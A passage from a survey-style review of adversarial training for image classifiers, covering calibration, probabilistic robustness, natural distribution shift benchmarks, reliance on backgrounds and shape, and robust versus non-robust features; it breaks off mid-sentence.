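A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence, it should get about 80% right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a network made 100 predictions with 90% confidence and got 74 right, the error would be 16 percentage points.

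This is close to the 16.6% calibration error that Kireev and colleagues measured for standard training on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training reduced the error to 10.8% with the best ℓ∞ budget and 10.5% with the best ℓ2 budget. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on unaltered pictures removes some of this overconfidence. After that correction, the errors were 11.3% for standard training, 6.7% for ℓ∞ and 5.8% for ℓ2, so adversarial training does more than lower confidence overall.

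On ImageNet-100-C, calibration error fell from 10.0% to 9.4% with ℓ2 training but rose to 12.4% with ℓ∞ training, which contradicts the paper's general claim that both improve it. Low calibration error does not by itself make a classifier useful. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than guessing. On CIFAR-10, calibration error kept falling as the budget grew, even after accuracy began to drop.

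### Training on natural perturbations

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, compared adversarial training with training on six kinds of change that photographs undergo in practice: elastic deformation, a large dot covering part of the picture, Gaussian noise, a wave-like distortion, altered colour saturation, and blur. They used a 152-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and four datasets of animals, birds, cars and other objects. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each change to lower the ordinary network's accuracy by ten points.

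Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on four of the five datasets and also reduced accuracy on naturally perturbed images. Training on natural perturbations mostly left clean accuracy intact, and on CIFAR-10 all six kinds of perturbation improved it. Training with elastic deformation, waves and occlusion carried over best to perturbations not used in training. Gulshad and colleagues report that these three even helped against adversarial attacks.

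That last result should be read with care, because matching perturbations by the harm they do makes the attack extremely weak. In their later study, which matches perturbations in the same way, Gulshad and Smeulders report a mean squared change to the CIFAR-10 pictures of 0.02 for the attack, 11.79 for Gaussian noise and 602.61 for the wave. If these figures all use the 0 to 255 scale, the attack moved a typical value by only 0.14 of a brightness step, far below the usual budget of 8. No leaderboard would count resistance to such an attack as adversarial robustness. The comparison also uses different corruptions and tests adversarial training at a budget below the 1/255 that worked best for Kireev and colleagues, so it does not contradict their gains on CIFAR-10-C.

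Gulshad and Smeulders train the network in two stages, first on unaltered pictures only, then on each picture both with and without a perturbation, weighting the two losses equally. They found that this gave better clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than replacing the original pictures with perturbed ones. Kireev and colleagues' remedy for σ-overfitting also relies on keeping unaltered pictures in the training data. This method doesn't compute an attack, so it avoids most of the computation of ten-step adversarial training.

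### Probabilistic robustness

The corruption benchmarks test a fixed list of changes. Probabilistic robustness, which Webb and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the list with random changes δ from a stated distribution. For a picture x with true label y, it is

PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ].

If a network classifies a picture correctly under 99 of 100 equally likely changes, its probabilistic robustness on that picture is 99%. The picture still counts as a failure in robust accuracy if the one change that fools the network is within the attacker's budget.

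In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) judged several kinds of adversarial training by this measure and proposed a new kind, PAT. They sampled 100 random changes per picture at several noise scales. The table shows their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with probabilistic robustness (PR) at the smallest and largest scales. The attack in the third column is 20-step PGD at 8/255.

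| Training | Clean | Under PGD | PR, scale 0.1 | PR, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| One-step (FGSM) | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Some of these PR figures are higher than clean accuracy, so they cannot be averages over all test pictures. They probably cover only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise, though the paper does not specify this. If so, multiplying each figure by clean accuracy gives a rough accuracy in noise. At scale 0.1, it would be 47% for standard training, 78% for PGD training and 79% for PAT. At scale 0.2, it would be 15%, 63% and 66%.

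Judged this way, ordinary adversarial training does very well, although its designers aimed only at the worst case. More strikingly, the one-step network has no resistance to PGD, presumably because of catastrophic overfitting, yet it withstands most random changes.

The two methods designed for probabilistic robustness improve little on PGD training. AT-PR, from 2025, looks for the widest region of high loss around a picture instead of the point of highest loss. It does no better than PGD training at the smaller scale and about one point better at the larger. PAT gains 0.3 points over PGD training at the smaller scale and 3.6 at the larger, but its accuracy under attack is 13 points lower. That trade may be worthwhile if the network is unlikely to be attacked.

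PAT finds its training examples by a noisy search that balances closeness to the original picture against high loss. It then multiplies each example's share of the training loss by a weight proportional to exp(−0.001 · L), where L is the example's loss. Zhang and colleagues credit much of the benefit to this weighting, which is meant to stop extreme examples from dominating. But the weights hardly differ, since a loss of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.9999 and a loss of 5 gives 0.995. Removing the weighting lowered PR at scale 0.2 by three points for a larger network on CIFAR-100 but made no difference for the 18-layer network. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so the three points may well be chance.

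The comparison also lacks a network trained on plain random noise, the obvious baseline when the test is random noise. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, such a network beat the adversarially trained one by nine points on shot noise and almost 13 on impulse noise. Until the comparison includes one, there is no good reason to choose PAT over adding noise to the training pictures.

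## Does it help when the photographs themselves change?

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on new photographs by roughly as much as one would expect from its lower accuracy on the original test set. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The adversarially trained network was 9.8 percentage points less accurate on the ImageNet test pictures and 10.3 points less accurate on a newly collected set of the same kind. The main exception is drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, on which adversarially trained networks often do better.

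### Test sets of unedited pictures

Several test sets measure how well ImageNet networks handle natural distribution shift. Nobody has altered the pictures in these sets to cause errors, but each one differs from the original photographs in its own way.

- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of the original test set with new photographs.
- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs that workers took of objects in their own homes, at varied angles and against varied backgrounds. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
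- ImageNet-A has web photographs from 200 classes. Its makers kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. The tester picks a frame, looks at the 20 or so frames around it, which look almost the same to a person, and scores the network on the one it handles worst.

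People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set, so harder pictures don't explain why a network does worse on it. Results on ImageNet-A need more careful interpretation, because its makers chose pictures that were hard for one particular network, ResNet-50. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did hardly better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

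### Effective and relative robustness

Suppose network A's accuracy falls from 80% on the original pictures to 75% on new ones, and network B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the new pictures, but it loses 14 points while A loses five. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should separate robustness from accuracy.

Their first measure, effective robustness, compares a network with what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

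ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original pictures, acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones, and β gives the accuracy that standard networks with the same acc₁ typically get on the new pictures. If standard networks that get 80% on the original pictures typically get 68% on the new ones, and those that get 90% typically get 80%, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B has −4.

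To find β, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of 78 standard networks, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 88% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 73%. The larger weight is meant to reflect that mistakes become harder to remove as fewer remain.

Effective robustness alone can make a harmful training method look good. The second measure, relative robustness, therefore compares the network f′ that a method produces with the same network f without it:

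τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If A were the result of adversarially training B, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. A would lose less accuracy on the new pictures than expected from its ordinary accuracy, but an engineer who cared only about accuracy would still be better off with B. Taori and colleagues call a method useful only if both measures are positive.

### What 204 networks showed

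Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions, which included natural shifts, corruptions and attacks. For standard networks, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and accuracy on ObjectNet closely (r² = 0.95). Most networks trained specially for robustness followed nearly the same relationship, so a method that improved accuracy on the new photographs had usually just improved accuracy in general.

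Robustness to attack did not predict robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the networks without standard training, the correlation between effective robustness under PGD and on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between effective robustness under corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. This may be partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varies, so there is little for other measures to predict. Even in the best case, a network trained with 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

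On video, by contrast, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This is not surprising, because the test resembles the one they trained for, with small changes between frames and a score that depends on the worst of them. But for ResNet-50, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The ordinary networks lost more accuracy from frame to frame, but they started so far ahead that they were still more accurate on the worst frames.

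On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network gained 22.7 points in effective robustness and 5.7 in relative robustness. It also had layers that smooth its internal values, so the gains may not come entirely from adversarial training. A network trained with AdvProp, which keeps separate normalisation values for adversarial pictures, had an effective robustness of 7.5 points.

### The same network trained both ways

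Liu and colleagues' benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet networks and gives a more direct comparison. They trained the adversarial versions against three-step PGD at 4/255 and mostly used ready-made networks for the standard versions, so the pairs may differ in other training details. The table shows their results for ResNet-50.

| Test set | Standard | Adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
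| ImageNet | 75.9% | 66.1% | −9.8 |
| ImageNet-Real (original pictures, revised labels) | 82.6% | 73.7% | −8.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3% | 53.0% | −10.3 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9% | 9.1% | −8.8 |
| ImageNet-V (objects from misleading viewpoints) | 12.5% | 7.5% | −5.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1% | 2.6% | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4% | 40.3% | +4.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 23.0% | 21.8% | −1.2 |
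| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs in artificial styles) | 7.4% | 13.2% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-C (100 minus mCE) | 23.3 | 15.3 | −8.0 |

The gain on ImageNet-A is an artefact of how the test set was chosen. It consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so the standard ResNet-50 scores close to zero and almost any other network would do better. Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-A accuracy of ConvNeXt-L, the largest convolutional network in the benchmark, from 41.3% to 14.1%.

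The other main results hold for most designs. ARES-Bench includes seven convolutional designs trained both with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet for all seven, by between 7 and 12 points, and raised it on ImageNet-R for six. Among transformers, Liu and colleagues single out ViT as an exception to the general decline. Adversarial training raised ViT-B's average score over all ten test sets from 35.8 to 39.1, but the standard version was weak for its size, scoring only 75.8% on ImageNet.

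These differences measure relative robustness. For a rough idea of effective robustness, one can compare an adversarially trained network with a standard network of another design that has almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-152, adversarial | VGG19, standard | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 72.2% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.0% | 59.7% | 66.2% | 66.9% |
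| ObjectNet | 13.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-V | 9.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.2% | 27.6% | 59.4% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.9% | 17.2% | 45.1% | 27.9% |

On ImageNetV2, the adversarially trained networks do about as well as their ordinary accuracy predicts. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, the ResNet-152 also matches its partner, but ConvNeXt-L is about two points behind. On renditions and sketches, both are 13 to 20 points ahead. This fits the large effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R. These networks have no smoothing layers. Differences in design may contribute to the gaps, although Taori and colleagues found that design made little difference to effective robustness.

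Anyone who mainly wants accuracy on new photographs would gain more from extra training data than from adversarial training. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on 14 million pictures raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 77.1% on ImageNetV2, from 27.1% to 30.6% on ObjectNet and from 53.5% to 64.2% on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training raised accuracy on ImageNet-R only to 59.4% and lowered it on the other two datasets.

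### Robust accuracy on shifted pictures

The comparisons so far concern accuracy without an attacker. Adversarial training gives much weaker protection when an attacker targets pictures unlike those in training. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran about 60,000 tests on 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained. They attacked pictures from 23 shifted sources: 15 kinds of corruption, four other test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R). They also attacked the original pictures in six ways not used in training, including larger budgets, another norm, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, and changes limited by perceptual distance.

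Running so many tests with AutoAttack would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used a method about 32 times faster, which they report gives similar results. The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Networks trained for | Shifted pictures | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 27 | 22 |

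Some individual shifts caused even larger losses. The robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks fell by 30 points on images with fog, 32 on images with altered contrast and 38 on CIFAR10-R, a set of renditions.

Part of the fall occurs because the networks make more mistakes on shifted pictures even without an attack. For the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original pictures to 76.0% on the shifted ones, and robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. Among pictures the network had classified correctly, the attacker therefore succeeded on about 24% of the original ones and about 42% of the shifted ones.

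Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the original pictures predicts robust accuracy on most shifted pictures well. For most shifts, a straight line relating the two explained over 90% of the variation between networks. The prediction was much less reliable for ImageNet-A, CIFAR10-R, noise, fog and contrast. Under Gaussian noise, networks lost nine points of robust accuracy on average, but one that had scored 60.9% on the original pictures lost 46. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not predict robust accuracy on shifted pictures.

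Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks also predicted robustness to larger budgets, other norms and colour shifts well. It barely predicted robustness to small movements of pixels or to one of the two perceptual attacks. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' earlier finding that the best network against ℓ∞ attacks may not be the best against attacks it was not trained on.

Li and colleagues say that progress on shifted data has diminishing returns, because the more robust networks lose more points. Averaged over both kinds of shift, the best CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, and a much weaker one's fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. But the two networks kept nearly the same share of their robust accuracy, 57% and 58% respectively. On shifted pictures alone, the better network kept a slightly larger share. Each point of robust accuracy gained on the original pictures still adds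 about 0.7 points elsewhere.

The fitted lines also predict that a network with 100% robust accuracy on the original pictures would reach 66% on shifted ones for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. The 66% is probably too high, since some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their labels. At 90% robust accuracy on the originals, near the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, the CIFAR-10 prediction is about 58%. These are long extrapolations from networks that reach at most 71%, and a new training method could depart from the trend.

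More training data, better architectures and larger networks all raised robust accuracy on shifted pictures, but methods designed only for natural shifts and corruptions did not. CARD-Deck, which led the RobustBench ranking for corruptions at the time, had 83.5% clean accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, well above the best adversarially trained network, but only 0.5% robust accuracy.

### Do robust networks rely more on backgrounds?

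In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) proposed that adversarial training can give poor results on new photographs because it makes a network rely more on spurious features. A spurious feature, such as the grass around a cow, often appears with the label but does not determine it, as a core feature like the cow's shape does. They argued that the network comes to use more spurious features because an attacker who can make only limited changes then has more features to corrupt.

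They proved a version of this for linear regression, where the network predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. If σ is the typical size of the prediction error without an attack, the expected squared error under attack is

σ² + 2√(2/π) · σ · a + a², with a = ε · ‖θ‖_q.

The quantity a is the furthest the attacker can move the prediction. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks.

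Suppose one predictor uses only the animal, with weights (1, 0) and σ = 0.1. Another uses the animal and the background equally, with weights (½, ½). Its σ is higher, at 0.2, because the background is sometimes misleading. The table gives their expected squared errors at ε = 0.5.

| Attack | Animal only | Animal and background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ℓ2 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 0.45 |
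| ℓ∞, background values three times as large | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Against an ℓ2 attacker, splitting the weight between the two features reduces the weight vector's length from 1 to 0.71, so using the background becomes worthwhile. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight doesn't help unless the background feature has larger values, which let the predictor give it a smaller weight. In the last row, the weights are (½, ⅙), and the attacker can move the prediction only two thirds as far.

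Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, one for each combination of two network sizes, two attack norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five attack budgets. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random classes. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds measures how much a network depends on the background. This drop was larger than with standard training for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For one ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the network with standard training.

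Another test, Waterbirds, pastes land birds and water birds onto pictures of land and water. In training, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did. The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training but weak for ℓ∞ training, since five or six networks out of ten is about what chance would give. Most of the leaderboard results in earlier sections come from ℓ∞ training.

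Lower accuracy may explain some of the effect. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites the ImageNet-9 researchers' conclusion that more accurate networks depend less on backgrounds. Since adversarial training lowers accuracy, a fair test would also compare each robust network with an equally accurate standard network.

The same problem weakens the evidence from ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on ObjectNet by accuracy on ImageNet and found a lower ratio for adversarially trained networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on nine qualities, similarly adjusts its figures for robustness to attack. But dividing by clean accuracy removes the influence of clean accuracy only if the two accuracies rise in proportion, and ObjectNet accuracy rises proportionally much faster than ImageNet accuracy. In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered the ratio for ResNet-152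 from 26% to 18%. VGG19 had a ratio of 19% with standard training and about the same ImageNet accuracy as the adversarially trained ResNet-152. Lower ImageNet accuracy alone could therefore account for nearly all of the drop.

The background explanation fits the results on ImageNetV2 and video frames, where the usual backgrounds remain and adversarially trained networks do at least as well as their accuracy predicts. It is harder to reconcile with the results on ImageNet-R. Paintings and sculptures also often lack the usual backgrounds, yet adversarially trained networks do much better on them than their accuracy predicts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on shape. Whatever the reason, relying more on backgrounds cannot be the only effect of adversarial training, or the most important one on every kind of picture.

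*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) derives conditions under which ℓ∞ changes make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. Averages show roughly why this can happen. Suppose the core feature points towards the correct class with an average strength of 1. A background feature of the same size points the right way in 75% of the training pictures and the wrong way in the rest, so its average strength is 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack that can change each feature by up to 0.3 reduces these averages to 0.7 and 0.2. The background feature therefore goes from half as informative as the core feature to less than a third.

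The reverse can also happen. If the background feature is twice as large and points the right way in 95% of pictures, its average strength is 1.8. The attack reduces that strength to 1.5, but the background feature goes from 1.8 times as informative as the core feature to 2.1 times. Whether ℓ∞ training helps therefore depends on how often the background matches the label and how easy it is to recognise. Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions on artificial data, which may be much simpler than photographs.

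*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a variant called inverse adversarial training shifts a network's attention towards the background, compared with ordinary adversarial training. It also reports that removing backgrounds lowers accuracy on classes where the background provides useful context, but changes it little or even improves it where the object is enough. A network that ignored backgrounds completely would therefore do worse on some classes.

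### Medical images

Spurious features are a serious problem in medicine. Moayeri and colleagues cite networks for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on markers specific to certain hospitals and then did poorly on images from other hospitals. If adversarial training increased this reliance, it could make such a network more dangerous to use at a new hospital.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained convolutional networks on five collections of small medical images. For the adversarially trained networks, they used TRADES at 4/255. They tested the networks on the original images and on copies with noise, blur, altered contrast and other corruptions. The table shows results for two of the collections. Each figure is the average of the accuracies for each class, so that common classes do not dominate.

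| Images | Training | Original | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images in all five collections and raised it on corrupted images in all but PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays. The gains are much larger than those on ImageNet photographs. One reason may be that these images are only 32 × 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, where adversarial training also helps with corruptions. Mouton and colleagues did not train any network on altered copies of the images to prepare it for the corruptions, and they acknowledge that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

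They also acknowledge that they tested only artificial corruptions and recommend testing on images from independent sources. Noise and blur leave a hospital's marker in place, so a network that relied on the marker could still do well in their tests and fail at another hospital.

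## What do adversarially trained networks learn, and does it match human vision?

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse and more on outlines, which people also use. But the resemblance to human vision is limited. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed. People mostly agreed with each other about what the pictures showed, but they agreed with each network only about half the time.

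### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Standard training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not a person can see it.

Their definitions use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if

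E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and it is robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted change:

E[ min { y · f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ] > 0.

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task has features of both kinds. Its reliable feature scores 0.90 without an attack and 0.84 when an attacker can change every value by 0.06. The score for the average of its 10,000 weak features falls from 0.95 to −0.95 under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore discourages networks from using the weak features, even though they help on ordinary pictures.

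Non-robust features are different from spurious ones. The grass around a cow is a spurious feature for recognizing the cow, but it is robust because small changes to the image cannot remove it.

### Two experiments with altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a CIFAR-10 training set that contained only robust features. For each training picture x, they picked another training picture at random and altered it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network had nearly the same values for it as for x. They labeled the altered picture with x's label. Any feature that the network ignored still came from the random picture, so it carried no information about the label. They built a control set the same way, using a network trained in the standard way. They then used standard training to train new networks on each set and tested them on the usual test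 pictures.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set gave some resistance to attack, although the new network never saw an adversarial example.

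The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

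In a harder version, every picture in a class received the same wrong label, so all the cats might be labelled "deer", for example. A network that learned from the visible animal would get the test pictures wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned a good deal from the tiny changes. The results on Restricted ImageNet were higher, at 87.9% and 64.4%, but 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs. Always answering "dog" would score about 58% unless the test set was rebalanced.

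The theory also explains why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were computed on. If several networks learn the same non-robust features from the data, a change that reverses those features will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the harder mislabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

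### Bugs as well as features

Gabriel Goh objected that the random-label experiment leaks some robust information, because a small change to an image can shift even a robust feature slightly towards the new label. He found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy. The leakage cannot explain the result of the harder version, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

Preetum Nakkiran raised a broader objection by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. These examples look more like faults in one network than features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and claimed only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

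Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments and measured how common each kind is. Training on the two mislabelled sets gave 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy. When they built the sets from adversarial examples designed not to fool other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, the attacked network went back to the original label for 86% of these examples, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

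To classify an attack, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. They measured how much the copies' average output changed under the attack, as a fraction of the typical difference between two ordinary pictures of the classes involved. A value near 1 means the attack changed features the copies also use, and a value near 0 means it exploited a fault in one network.

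For a network with standard training, 40% of successful attacks at 3/255 scored below 0.1, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Nearly all attacks on ordinary networks at the usual budget of 8/255 are therefore of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. For an adversarially trained network, 37% of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.1. Changing the features its copies shared took an average ℓ∞ perturbation of about 13/255, compared with about 3/255 for standard training. This is direct evidence that adversarial training makes a network use more robust features. One weakness of the measure is that copies with the same design may share a fault unrelated to useful features.

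The robust training set fared worse in their replication. A network trained on it scored 42.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%. These figures come from attacks targeted at chosen wrong classes, so they are not comparable with AutoAttack results. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 still changed features that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned non-robust features again, even though the training images were meant to contain none. Removing such features from the data once is not enough, which may be why adversarial training has to keep attacking the current network.

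### Shape and texture

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, using pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Convolutional networks with standard training on ImageNet tended to classify these pictures by texture. Adding photographs repainted in artificial styles to the training set reduced this bias.

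Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training also reduces reliance on texture. They trained 18-layer networks on Caltech-256 (photographs of 257 kinds of object) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), then repainted the test pictures to destroy most of the texture but keep the outlines. They measured each network's accuracy only on repainted pictures whose originals it had classified correctly. As a control, they included an undertrained ordinary network whose accuracy on unaltered pictures was about as low as that of the adversarially trained ones.

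| Training | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 72.2% | 21.1% | 61.9% | 20.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |

The control shows that low clean accuracy does not by itself produce the improvement. But every network failed on more than three quarters of the repainted pictures, so none recognises shape nearly as well as a person does. The scoring also favours the adversarially trained networks, because it leaves out their extra mistakes on clean pictures. On Caltech-256, the network trained at 8/255 classified about 13% of all test pictures correctly both before and after repainting, slightly fewer than the 14% for standard training. On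 Tiny ImageNet, the gain is large whether or not those mistakes are counted.

In a second test, Zhang and Zhu pushed every pixel value v towards black or white:

v → ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p).

At p = 2 nothing changes, at p = 8 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = 1024 the picture is almost pure black and white in each colour. This operation removes texture but keeps contours, and the adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy than the ordinary ones. The operation also sharpens edges, so this is not a test of shape alone. Adversarially trained networks do badly when contrast is low, so they might do well here just because the contrast is high.

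Zhang and Zhu also cut pictures into a grid of two, four or eight patches per side and shuffled the patches, which destroys the shape but keeps most of the texture. They present the results as further evidence that adversarially trained networks depend on shape. Maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer also support this, since they mostly followed object contours for adversarially trained networks but were noisy for ordinary ones.

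Texture is largely fine detail, so the shift towards shape may happen because the networks rely less on high frequencies, which also explains the results on noise and fog. A network can rely on outlines without having learned what a cat's body looks like.

Features learned in adversarial training are often useful for other tasks, where the benefit is higher accuracy rather than resistance to attack. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were often more accurate than ordinary ones after being adjusted to a new classification task, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

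### Pictures that influence people and neurons

If a network responds to the same things as a person, a picture computed to change the network's answer should also affect the person. Reznik and colleagues cite several studies that found such effects with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used pictures optimised on these networks to change what people reported seeing, and other researchers used such pictures to control the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of non-human primates. In 2026, Prince and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones.

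In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared networks using pictures computed to make two MNIST networks or two CIFAR-10 networks disagree. When only one network had adversarial training, people tended to agree with that one. When both had adversarial training, people often could not recognise anything in the pictures.

These findings are good evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision in some respects, but not that a network and a person put the boundary between two categories in the same place. A change to an image that makes both more likely to answer "dog" shows only that they respond to some of the same things.

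### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested the categories themselves with four robust ImageNet networks: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. They avoided unrecognisable pictures by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For each pair of networks, they chose two classes A and B and looked for a picture x that minimised

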